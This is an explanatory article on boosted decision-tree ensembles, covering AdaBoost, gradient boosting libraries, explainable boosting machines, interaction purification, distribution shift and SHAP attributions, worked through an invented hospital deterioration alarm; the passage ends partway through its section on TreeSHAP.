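# Boosted tree ensembles: interpretability and robustness under distribution shift

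## What a boosted tree ensemble is, and what is asked of it

A boosted tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training builds the trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The method dates from the 1990s and remains a standard choice for tabular data, with a row for each patient, loan or machine and a column for each measurement. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for classifying such data and adds that the most accurate classifiers are often the hardest to audit.

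Someone building or approving a classifier of this kind for a hospital ward needs to know, besides its average accuracy, why it put a particular patient at high risk and whether it stays accurate with a loose sensor or after a move to another ward. They also need to know whether staff can rely on it as a monitor, meaning a component that watches a process and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. Small trees seem to help explain a prediction because a person can read each one. A sum of several hundred is harder to read, and researchers disagree about whether it still counts as readable.

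### Trees, stumps and features

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. A case starts at the first test, called the root, and each answer sends it down a branch to either another test or an end point, called a leaf. In a boosted ensemble, each leaf holds a number, which is the tree's output for every case that lands there. The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests, or splits, on any path from the root to a leaf. Boosting mostly uses shallow trees, of depth 1 to about 4. A tree of depth 1 has one split and two leaves, and is called a decision stump.

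In his *Foundations of Machine Learning* lecture slides, Mohri notes that practitioners quite often boost only stumps, and he points to a problem that stumps cannot learn. Suppose a machine has two sensors that should agree, and a fault exists when exactly one of them reads high. If all four combinations of readings are equally common, a split on either sensor leaves half the cases on each side faulty, so no stump does better than chance. Adding stumps together does not help, because each sensor's effect on the sum is the same whatever the other sensor reads. A tree of depth 2 can express the rule.

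How much a reader learns from a tree also depends on what its tests refer to. Many inputs are engineered features, which people compute from raw data, such as a ten-minute average or a count of missed heartbeats. *Interpretable Classification of Time Series Using Euler Characteristic Surfaces* (Luwang, Majhi and colleagues, 2026) uses features that are much further removed from the raw data. The method turns a heart trace into a cloud of points, links points that lie close together, and counts points minus links plus triangles and so on. This gives one whole number for each linking distance and stretch of time. A threshold on one of these numbers reached 98% accuracy on ECG5000, a public benchmark, and a boosted ensemble over all of them reached 98.6%. The team claims that the boosted version keeps full interpretability, since every decision traces back to particular distances and stretches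 of time. Decisions can be traced this way, but a cardiologist would still need someone to explain what the distances and times show about what is wrong with the heartbeat.

### A small patient alarm

In an invented example, a hospital alarm estimates the probability that a patient will deteriorate in the next few hours. Its two inputs are R, the breathing rate in breaths per minute, and D, the drop in oxygen saturation from the patient's earlier level, in percentage points. D is a very simple engineered feature. The alarm starts from a constant intercept of −2.0 and adds the outputs of three stumps.

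| Test | If yes | If no | Patient with R = 32, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R above 24 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| D above 4 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| R above 30 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

For the patient in the last column the sum is −2.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.0. This sum s is the log-odds score, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of deterioration. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns it back into a probability, here 0.73. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. With so few thresholds the alarm can produce only six different scores, shown here with their probabilities:

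| | D of 4 or less | D above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| R of 24 or less | −2.6 (0.07) | −1.4 (0.20) |
| R above 24, up to 30 | −1.1 (0.25) | 0.1 (0.52) |
| R above 30 | −0.2 (0.45) | 1.0 (0.73) |

If the alarm sounds whenever the probability exceeds one half, it sounds in two of the six cells, both with a marked drop in oxygen.

### How AdaBoost builds the sum

A training algorithm has to find the tests and the numbers. AdaBoost, which dates from 1995, does so by changing how much each training case counts. In the version that Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, lay out, every tree answers +1 or −1, and all cases start with equal weights that add up to 1. In each round the algorithm trains a small tree on the weighted cases and adds up the weights of those that the tree gets wrong. This total is the tree's weighted error, e. The tree receives a weight of its own in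 the final vote,

½ ln((1 − e)/e),

which is zero for a tree no better than a coin toss (e = 0.5) and 1.10 for a tree with e = 0.1. The algorithm then raises the weights of the misclassified cases, lowers the others, and rescales so that the total is 1 again. The next tree trains on the new weights. The finished classifier adds up all the votes, each times its tree's weight, and takes the sign of the sum.

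If ten patients each have a weight of 0.1 and a stump misclassifies three of them, e is 0.3 and the stump's weight in the vote is 0.42. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each misclassified patient by exp(0.42), about 1.53, and the weight of each other patient by exp(−0.42), about 0.65. After rescaling, the three misclassified patients weigh 0.167 each and the other seven 0.071 each. The three now carry half the total weight, so the same stump would do no better than chance in the next round, and the algorithm has to choose a different one.

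Freund and Schapire prove that the share of training cases the whole ensemble gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(e(1 − e)) over all rounds. If every tree had e = 0.3, each round would multiply the bound by 0.917, and after a hundred rounds it would be below 0.02%. Reaching that figure requires finding a tree with e = 0.3 in every round, even as the weight builds up on the hardest training cases. On new cases, Freund and Schapire report that boosting often avoids overfitting even after thousands of rounds, though not always, and they warn that it seems especially susceptible to noise. The reweighting makes this warning plausible, because a patient whose outcome was recorded incorrectly is repeatedly counted as an error and keeps gaining weight.

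### From reweighting to gradient boosting

The weights can also be understood as slopes of a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are, and this interpretation led to the methods in use today. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) describes AdaBoost as a step-by-step search for a low value of such a loss. AdaBoost's loss is the sum of exp(−yf) over the training cases, where y is the true answer (+1 or −1) and f is the weighted sum of votes. The weight of a case is proportional to how much this loss would fall if f for that case moved slightly towards the right answer.

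A different loss gives different weights. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yf)), the weight of a case is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yf)). The difference matters most for cases the model gets badly wrong. A case at yf = −5 counts 148 times as much as a borderline case (yf = 0) under the exponential loss, but only about twice as much under the logistic loss.

Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) turned this observation into a general method, gradient boosting. The model starts as the best single constant. In each round, the algorithm computes the negative gradient for every training case, which is the direction and size of the change in the score that would lower the loss fastest. It then fits a small tree to these values by least squares, sets the leaf values to reduce the loss, and adds the tree to the sum. With squared error as the loss, the negative gradient is the residual,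 the true value minus the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome on the log-odds scale, it is y − p, where y is now 1 or 0 and p is the predicted probability. For the patient at 0.73, this is 0.27 if she deteriorates and −0.73 if she recovers. (Friedman's two-class score is half the log-odds, so his formulas have extra factors of two.)

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are three widely used implementations of gradient boosting. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and adds a penalty for every leaf and for large leaf values. The best value for a leaf is then the sum of y − p over its cases, divided by the sum of p(1 − p) plus a constant λ. If the model so far has only the alarm's intercept, p is 0.12 for everyone. For a leaf with ten patients, four of whom deteriorated, λ = 0 gives a value of 2.67. This is too large, since 1.59 would be enough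 to raise the leaf's predicted probability to 0.4. With λ = 1 the value is 1.37. The software then multiplies each new tree's leaf values by a fixed factor, and a factor of 0.1 reduces 1.37 to 0.14. Such small steps are one reason real ensembles have hundreds of trees. XGBoost also learns a default branch at each split for cases with a missing value, so a patient without an oxygen reading still gets a score, even if nobody has noticed that the sensor came off.

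Chen and Guestrin report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, used XGBoost. LightGBM's main improvement was speed. Ke et al. (2017) report training up to 20 times faster than conventional gradient boosting at almost the same accuracy. CatBoost addresses a flaw in gradient boosting itself. Ordinary gradient boosting computes the gap for a training case with a model already trained on that case's answer, so the gaps differ from those on new cases. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) call this "prediction shift", which is unrelated to a change in the population. They counter it by putting the cases in random order and computing each gap with a model trained only on earlier cases. CatBoost also has its own way of handling categories such as a ward or a diagnosis.

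### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Friedman described boosted trees as interpretable in 2001, but Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) listed them with deep neural networks among the complex classifiers. The three-stump alarm is interpretable by construction, meaning that its own parts can be read directly as the explanation. For a large ensemble, people usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. A common kind is SHAP values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features.

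Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same function and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A user who knows that one in ten explanations is wrong cannot tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

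Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. In her work on the New York power grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results led her team to correct the data, which improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

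Later evidence fits Rudin's account less well. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) used five meaningful features to predict whether the ground slid sideways at 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. XGBoost was right at 84% of the test sites. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a boosted model restricted to one readable curve per feature plus selected pairs of features, was right at 80%. Part of the gap may exist because the team tuned XGBoost but ran the EBM on default settings. Even so, four percentage points is a larger gap than Rudin's account suggests for a clean table with five columns.

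The same study also supports her. One of the EBM's curves lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was very shallow, which is the opposite of the physical effect. The team could see the error, trace it to only 21 training sites, two of which had slid, and edit the curve. In an earlier XGBoost model of theirs, stronger shaking lowered the predicted chance of sliding. Hsiao and colleagues write that post-hoc methods can expose a mistake like that but cannot correct it.

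Rudin's argument doesn't quite fit boosted trees, because nothing in them is hidden. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of 200 trees of depth 4, with one variable appearing in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds. Such a model can have 3,000 splits, and a single prediction can pass through 800 of them. A list of all 800 with the leaf values would be a true explanation but useless to a doctor. Any explanation short enough to use leaves something out, so one also needs to know how much it omits.

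### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when someone retrains the model or slightly changes the input. People tend to want both, and can easily take one as evidence for the other.

A simple rule such as "high risk because the patient is on the respiratory ward" would be a stable but unfaithful explanation of the alarm, which has no input for the ward. Patients there breathe fast, so the rule agrees with most of the alarm's predictions, and it stays the same when the alarm is retrained on another year of records.

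For the reverse case, suppose the hospital also records heart rate, which tends to rise along with breathing rate. On a slightly different sample of patients, training might pick "heart rate above 120" for the third stump instead of "R above 30", with the same leaf values. A patient with R = 32, D = 5 and a heart rate of 125 gets a score of 1.0 from both versions. Reading the contributions off the stumps gives breathing +2.0 and oxygen +1.0 for the old model, and breathing +1.2, heart rate +0.8 and oxygen +1.0 for the new one. Each explanation is exactly true of its own model, but a doctor who saw both would wonder why they differ. Even without retraining, an increase in R from 30 to 31 breaths per minute moves the third stump's output from −0.1 to +0.8, so a faithful explanation has to jump too.

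### Noise and shift

Both properties concern the explanation. The prediction itself can be wrong because the data contain errors or the world has changed since training.

Label noise means wrong answers in the training data. For example, a patient may deteriorate just after a transfer, while the first ward's records list a stable stay. Measurement noise means errors in the input values, in training or in use. Its effect on trees depends on whether the error moves an input across a threshold. For a patient with R = 26 and a true drop of 3 points, a sensor reading of 5 raises the score from −1.1 to 0.1 and sets off the alarm. The same two-point error at a true drop of 8 doesn't change the score, because no threshold lies nearby.

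Distribution shift is a change in the population from which cases are drawn. Schapire derives his error bounds for new cases by assuming that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Cases that meet this assumption are in-distribution, and cases from a different population are out-of-distribution. We distinguish three kinds of shift, writing X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

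Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). For example, if the hospital moves the alarm to a lung ward, far more patients have a breathing rate above 30, but the risk at any given R and D stays the same. More patients now fall in a range where the alarm may have had few training cases, as the shallow-groundwater sites did at Christchurch.

Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, P(Y). Suppose a bad flu winter raises the share of patients who deteriorate from 12% to 30%, but the distribution of readings within each group, those who deteriorate and those who stay stable, is the same as before. Every patient's true log-odds of deteriorating then rise by the same amount, about 1.15. If the correct probability for the patient with R = 32 and D = 5 was 0.73, it is now about 0.90. Raising the model's intercept by that amount in log-odds would correct the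 alarm.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. For example, if the ward starts giving extra oxygen early, a patient whose saturation still drops by 5 points is sicker than the same drop used to imply. A new intercept will not fix this, because the stump on D has the wrong values. If the mix of readings stays the same, staff can detect the change only from patients' outcomes.

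## Choosing a tree depth and form that a reviewer can read

A doctor needs only two curves to check the patient alarm's three trees, one for each feature. Two of the trees are stumps that test the breathing rate R, so we can add their outputs in advance for every value of R. The sum is −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 up to 24 breaths per minute, 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 above 24 and up to 30, and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 above 30. The third tree is a stump that tests the oxygen drop D, and it contributes −0.2 up to 4 points and +1.0 above that. Each curve is a shape function, which gives one feature's whole contribution to the score at each of its values.

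Merging stumps like this doesn't change any patient's score. Five hundred stumps on R and D would still make two curves, only with more steps. Statisticians have fitted models of this form, an intercept plus one curve per feature, since the 1980s, and call them generalized additive models.

### What each level of depth adds

In a tree of depth 2, the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. Suppose training adds a fourth tree to the alarm, and this tree gives +0.8 if R is above 24 and D is above 4, and 0 otherwise. Adding a curve for R to a curve for D cannot express this, because the 0.8 applies only when both conditions hold. A reader now also needs a table or heatmap with R along one side and D along the other. A depth-2 tree may test three different features, one at the root and one on each branch, but each leaf depends on at most two of them, so pairwise tables are enough.

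Trees of depth d allow interactions of up to d features. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. A reviewer can read the interaction of one pair from a heatmap, but a triple needs a stack of heatmaps, one for each interval of the third feature. Depth therefore matters more to a reviewer than the number of trees. A thousand stumps on two features add up to two curves, one per feature, whereas ten trees of depth 4 can have 160 leaves with four conditions each.

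### Dividing an effect between curves and tables

Even at depth 2, the same model can have several readings. One analyst might say that the fourth tree adds 0.8 only when a patient has both fast breathing and an oxygen drop. Another might say that each sign adds 0.8 and that the table subtracts 0.8 whenever at least one is present. Both descriptions give every patient the same score, but the signs seem to reinforce each other in the first and duplicate each other in the second. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that additive models with interactions allow such contradictory readings unless someone fixes a rule for dividing up the effects.

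They recommend the functional ANOVA decomposition, which assigns as much of the effect as possible to the single-feature curves. The table keeps only what the curves cannot express, which they call a pure interaction. Every row and column of the table must average zero, with each cell weighted by its share of cases. The curves must also average zero, and the intercept takes up the rest. Only one decomposition meets these conditions unless the data are degenerate, for example because two features always move together.

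Their algorithm, called purification, moves averages out of the table and into the curves and the intercept. The fourth tree, for example, has 0.8 in one cell and 0 in the other three. If all four cells are weighted equally, the row for fast breathing averages 0.4. Moving that amount to R's curve leaves −0.4 and +0.4 in the row, while the row for slow breathing stays at zero. The columns now average −0.2 for small oxygen drops and +0.2 for large ones, and these amounts move to D's curve. The table then holds +0.2 for fast breathing with a large drop and for slow breathing with a small drop, and −0.2 in the other two cells. Finally, R's curve averages 0.2, which moves to the intercept.

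The fourth tree is now a constant of 0.2, an effect of ±0.2 for each feature, and a pure interaction of ±0.2. The other analyst's version reduces to the same numbers. The remaining table has the same form as the two-sensor fault that stumps could not learn, where all that matters is whether the sensors agree. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when the weights are equal, and that with other weights each pass at least halves the averages still left in the table.

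The weights affect the answer. In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 80 have neither sign, 10 have only fast breathing, 5 have only the oxygen drop, and 5 have both. With these weights, the fourth tree's effect of fast breathing (the gap between the two ends of its curve) is 0.18 instead of 0.40, because two thirds of the patients with fast breathing have no oxygen drop, and the tree adds nothing to their scores. The effect of the oxygen drop also falls, from 0.40 to 0.33, although no prediction has changed. Lengerich and colleagues argue for weighting by the true distribution of the data, but that distribution has to be estimated, and in their experiments the choice of estimate sometimes changed the effects dramatically.

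The raw and purified effects can differ enough to mislead people. In a depth-2 XGBoost model of Californian house prices, the raw table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, that peak disappeared and the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco became visible. In an XGBoost model of the COMPAS scores, purification reversed the sign of many single-feature effects. Purified curves can also be rougher than the originals, because some of the roughness was hidden in the interaction tables.

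### How an explainable boosting machine is trained

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) produces curves and tables by design, so nobody has to recover them from a finished ensemble. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced it in a software library of the same name. Training has five steps.

1. **Binning.** The software sorts the values of each feature into bins and treats all values in a bin alike. A finished curve is a lookup table with one number per bin.
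2. **Starting score.** Every case starts with the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. In the alarm this is the intercept of −2.0.
3. **Round-robin boosting.** The algorithm fits a very small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, multiplies its output by a small learning rate, and adds it to the model. It then does the same with only the second feature, and so on through all features and back to the first. At the end it adds up each feature's trees to make one curve. In the default settings that Hsiao and colleagues used for the Christchurch sites, trees have at most three leaves, the learning rate is 0.01, and training runs for up to 5,000 rounds. It stops early if 50 rounds bring no improvement on held-out data.
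4. **Choosing pairs.** A procedure called FAST ranks all pairs of features by how far each could reduce the errors that remain. The best pairs then go through round-robin boosting of their own. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) gives the default number as ten.
5. **Centring.** The software subtracts from each curve and table its average over the training data, and adds these averages to the intercept.

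The software also trains on several random samples of the data and averages the results. The steps are very small so that the order of the features hardly matters. If breathing rate and heart rate carry much the same information, their two curves share the effect, instead of nearly all of it going to whichever feature is fitted first.

Centring changes the intercept and the contributions but not the alarm's output. Suppose that, of the 100 patients, 85 have an R of 24 or less, 10 are between 24 and 30, and 5 are above 30. R's curve then averages −0.13 and D's averages −0.08. After centring, R contributes −0.27, 1.23 or 2.13, D contributes −0.12 or 1.08, and the intercept is −2.21. The patient with R = 32 and D = 5 still scores −2.21 + 2.13 + 1.08 = 1.0. The intercept is now the average score on the ward, and each contribution shows how far a feature moves the patient's score from that average.

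Centring determines only the constants, although Hsiao and colleagues say it makes the model's terms identifiable, meaning that only one set of terms fits. A whole curve in R that averages zero can still move between R's own curve and the table for R and D, and only purification determines where it goes. EBMs need less purification than depth-2 XGBoost because they fit the curves first and use the tables only for what is left. Even so, Lengerich and colleagues found that purifying an EBM-type model of deaths in intensive care clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions.

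### Constraints in ordinary libraries

A team that already uses XGBoost or LightGBM can get much of this readability by changing the settings. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, demonstrates this on 82,017 synthetic insurance claims by injured workers, with ten features. Setting the maximum depth to 1 gave a model of 484 stumps, which merge into ten curves, one per feature. In that model, being female raises the expected cost by about 38% (0.32 on the log scale), whatever the values of the other nine features.

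Mayer's other model has trees of depth 2 and an interaction constraint, which lists the groups of features that may occur together on one path through a tree. He put the date of the accident and the worker's sex each in its own group and let the other eight features interact freely. A single curve completely describes the effect of each of those two features. A hospital could do the same for any feature that regulators will ask about, such as age, and let the vital signs interact.

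Most libraries also offer monotonicity constraints, which force the model's output to only rise or only fall as a feature increases. One could require that the alarm's score never drops as R increases. This would rule out some absurd curves, but it would be a mistake if the ward has patients on opioids, for whom very slow breathing is a danger sign.

In the Christchurch model, constraining groundwater depth during training could have prevented the curve that made shallow groundwater look safe. Hsiao and colleagues instead corrected the shapes after training, which reduced accuracy by 4–5%. They suspect that the original curve was compensating for a missing variable such as soil type. If so, a curve with the right physical shape still contains no information about the soil, and the model's predictions at the affected sites now depend more on the engineers' expectations than on data.

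### Equally accurate curves that disagree

Restricting the form may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared additive models on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. XGBoost with stumps, XGBoost with trees of depth 3 and an EBM without pairs each averaged 0.866, but their scores differed on some datasets. On MIMIC-II, a dataset of deaths in intensive care, stumps reached 0.835, depth 3 reached 0.847, and a random forest (an average of many deep trees) reached 0.860.

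Equally accurate models can have different curves. On records of re-arrest among defendants in Broward County, Florida, the EBM's curve showed a clear effect for race. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy version, which picks the most useful feature in each round, as ordinary boosting does. Its curve for race was almost flat, although its AUC was nearly identical (0.745 against 0.743). Greedy boosting tends to draw as much signal as possible from the strongest features, which leaves little for a weaker feature correlated with them. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to race.

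Chang and colleagues report that the greedy version also did worse on small groups. Its loss was 0.5% higher than the EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy version did better than the EBM for the 11 Native American defendants. A dataset on incomes gives firmer evidence. There, the greedy version's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other".

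In all these models, each curve shows exactly what the model computes, but the curves differ in how well they describe the data. On MIMIC-II, the tree-based curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood had a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The drop appeared because doctors rarely took this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A spline, the traditional smooth curve, missed the drop and got the risk wrong for patients with values near 332.

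Other jumps are harder to judge. Risk rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those round numbers, much as more aggressive treatment made asthma look protective in a well-known pneumonia model. However, when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so at least part of the pattern may come from approximating a curve with steps. A monotonicity constraint would remove the dips, which would improve the model if they are artefacts but make it less accurate if they reflect treatment.

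Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models, and their final ranking puts the EBM marginally above stump XGBoost. Rich Caruana, one of the coauthors, also helped develop the EBM. Their experiments also support the more modest practice of training two or three model forms of similar accuracy and asking about every curve on which they differ.

### Rules, and trees that share no variables

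EBMs do not automatically detect interactions among more than two features. In Krishnamoorthy's example, a diagnosis of breast cancer may depend jointly on the size of the cell nuclei, the irregularity of their borders and their texture. Several other methods include such interactions but are designed to limit their number.

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, grows an ensemble of trees and turns the paths through them into rules, such as "R above 24 and D above 4". It then fits a regression on those rules, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. FIGS grows a small number of trees at the same time and adds up their outputs. SIRUS grows a forest and keeps only the rules that occur often in it.

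Each rule from these methods is readable, but the rules overlap. Krishnamoorthy fitted RuleFit to measurements of 200 crabs and found two rules on the same three variables with almost the same thresholds. Each rule covered 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs were covered by both. One rule had a coefficient of −1.23 and the other +0.17. Their combined effect on a crab covered by both is −1.06, so someone who reads only the rule with +0.17 gets the direction wrong. Across five datasets, the average number of RuleFit rules that applied to a case ranged from 7 to 19, and 35 rules applied to one case.

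His own method prevents trees from sharing variables, so the alarm's two thresholds on R would have to go in the same tree instead of separate stumps. The method first builds a vocabulary of raw variables, yes-or-no patterns that combine up to two of them, and optionally simple arithmetic on pairs, such as products. It then boosts up to ten trees, each with at most 12 leaves. Finally, it discards the leaf values and re-estimates them all together in one penalised regression, which also includes vocabulary items that no tree has used. Keeping the original leaf values instead lowered the mean AUC by 0.022.

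Despite the name "source-disjoint", the leftover items can reuse a tree's variables. Krishnamoorthy states in one proposition that they never do, but the algorithm as printed and his account of the experiments both allow it. A version that forbids all reuse cuts the leftover items from about 12 per model to between one and two, and lowers the mean AUC from 0.830 to 0.813.

### Counting what a reviewer must read

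Krishnamoorthy compares these different models by counting conditions. A model's audit load is the number of conditions on all paths to its active leaves, plus any stand-alone terms. A prediction's audit load is the number of conditions that apply to that case. The alarm has three stumps with two leaves each, so a reviewer reads six conditions for the model and three for a patient. His comparison, published in August 2026, covers twelve datasets, mostly clinical. Medians are in brackets.

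| Method | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 (14) |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 (68) |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 (217) |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 (15) |

The source-disjoint trees were only slightly less accurate than XGBoost overall, but they lost on eleven datasets and tied on one. The EBM was the most accurate model, and its prediction for a single patient was as quick to check as that of the source-disjoint trees, because a reviewer looks up only one bin for each feature or pair. The mean number of conditions in the whole EBM is large because of one dataset, seizure recordings with 178 features. The EBM for that dataset had 145,155 conditions, nearly nine tenths of the total over all twelve datasets. The median describes the EBM's size better, since it had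 fewer conditions than XGBoost on nine of the twelve.

The accuracy figures also warrant some caution because ten of the twelve datasets have fewer than 500 rows, and small datasets tend to favour restricted models, which have less room to fit noise. On one of these ten, with data on 88 patients after surgery, every method did worse than guessing. On the much larger Christchurch dataset, XGBoost with trees of depth 8 instead outperformed the EBM.

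Counting conditions also overstates how hard a curve is to read, because nobody reads an EBM bin by bin. For a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the EBM has 12,593 conditions, but a reviewer would see 30 curves and perhaps ten heatmaps, and would notice an odd dip at a glance. Reviewing them would still take an afternoon, and 178 curves would be much more work. The count also overstates the difficulty of reading XGBoost stumps, since 200 stumps on one feature have 400 conditions before merging but form a single curve afterwards.

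The count also does not measure how hard a condition is to understand, as Krishnamoorthy acknowledges. He calls for studies with human experts to find out whether a lower audit load saves time or improves decisions. In his rules for the heart disease data, one condition requires that resting blood pressure multiplied by the code for a thallium scan result exceeds 290. Another takes the code for the type of chest pain and subtracts an exercise electrocardiogram measurement. Each counts as one condition, but neither corresponds to anything a cardiologist would recognise. Leaving out this kind of arithmetic looks worthwhile for a hospital. It reduced the mean number of conditions from 72 to 62, and the mean AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.819, a difference that was not statistically clear.

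### When the features themselves are unreadable

This difficulty is much greater in the heartbeat classifier of Luwang and colleagues, which uses counts of points, links and triangles. Yet its smallest version is only one stump. The stump looks at time steps 98 to 112 of a 140-step heartbeat, links points within a distance of about 0.11, and assigns the heartbeat to class 1 if the resulting count is above 3. Its audit load by Krishnamoorthy's measure is two conditions, one for each leaf.

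The count, known in mathematics as the Euler characteristic, is the number of separate clusters of points, minus the number of loops, plus the number of enclosed hollows. The rule therefore can't distinguish four clusters from five clusters and a loop, because both give a value of 4. Luwang and colleagues interpret the stump as picking up structural differences in the heart's dynamics near the end of the beat. From this, a doctor would know which part of the beat to examine but not which structural difference to look for.

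For the boosted version, the team offers a heatmap of the total voting weight of the stumps on each feature. The heatmap leaves out thresholds and directions, so two stumps that vote in opposite directions on the same feature add up in the heatmap, although they partly cancel in the score. Merging the stumps into shape functions would be just as easy and would keep this information. Doing so would matter most for the team's epilepsy dataset, where no single count is good enough. One stump missed 23% of the seizures in that dataset, and an ensemble of 81 stumps, with the weight spread over many features, missed 15%.

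A reviewer catches a wrong curve mainly by comparing it with what they expect to see. The engineers at Christchurch had expectations about groundwater, and a nurse would notice if the alarm's score fell as patients lost oxygen. Nobody has a similar expectation about the number of clusters minus loops at a distance of 0.11. This is a risk for the heartbeat data because all the ECG5000 recordings come from one person. If the stump has learned a peculiarity of that person's heart, neither the high test accuracy nor reading the rule would reveal it.

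## Explaining a single prediction

Teams often keep an ensemble that is too large to read in full because it is slightly more accurate or already in service, and they explain its predictions one at a time. Many people start with the feature importances built into tree libraries. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes two widely used scores. Gain is the total reduction in the loss from all the splits on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits.

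Both scores describe the whole model, so they are the same for every patient on the ward. They can also move in the wrong direction when the model changes, as Lundberg and colleagues show with two small trees that score the risk of a disease. Model A gives 80 points to someone with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. In model B a cough adds 10 points, so a cough alone gives 10 and both symptoms give 90. Model A's tree splits on fever first and model B's on cough first. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, cough gets these scores:

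| Score for cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (drop in mean squared error) | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP value for someone with both symptoms | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in model B, yet its gain and split count both fall. When a rule needs two conditions, most of the reduction in error comes at the lower split, so the feature lower in the tree gets more gain. Lundberg and colleagues call a score inconsistent if it can fall when the model relies more on the feature. Inconsistent scores are a poor basis for ranking features, even for the model as a whole.

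### The Shapley rule

SHAP values divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's profit among its members. Here the features are the members. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

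The formula is easier to follow if we imagine revealing the features one at a time. Each feature changes the expected output when we reveal it, and its SHAP value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders. In model B, the expected output is 25 when nothing is known, 50 when only the cough is known, 45 when only the fever is known and 90 when both are known. Cough therefore adds 25 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, an average of 35. Fever adds 20 or 40, an average of 30. The two SHAP values add up to 65, the difference between the expected output when both features are known and when neither is.

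*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) lists four conditions, and Shapley proved that only his rule meets them all. The values must add up to the gap. A feature that never changes the expected output, whatever else is known, must get zero. Two features with interchangeable effects must get equal values. If two models are added together, each feature's value must be the sum of its values for the two models.

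The Shapley axioms are conditions on fair division, and whether people want explanations to meet them is a separate question. Lundberg and colleagues showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between fever and cough. They chose the equal split, which is also the Shapley answer, most often. This is weak evidence that people want explanations to meet the axioms, because the case was very simple.

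### How TreeSHAP makes the sum computable

Applying the formula directly requires going through every subset of the features, and 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets. Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that avoids this by using the structure of the trees. It can process one tree at a time and add up the results, because a feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

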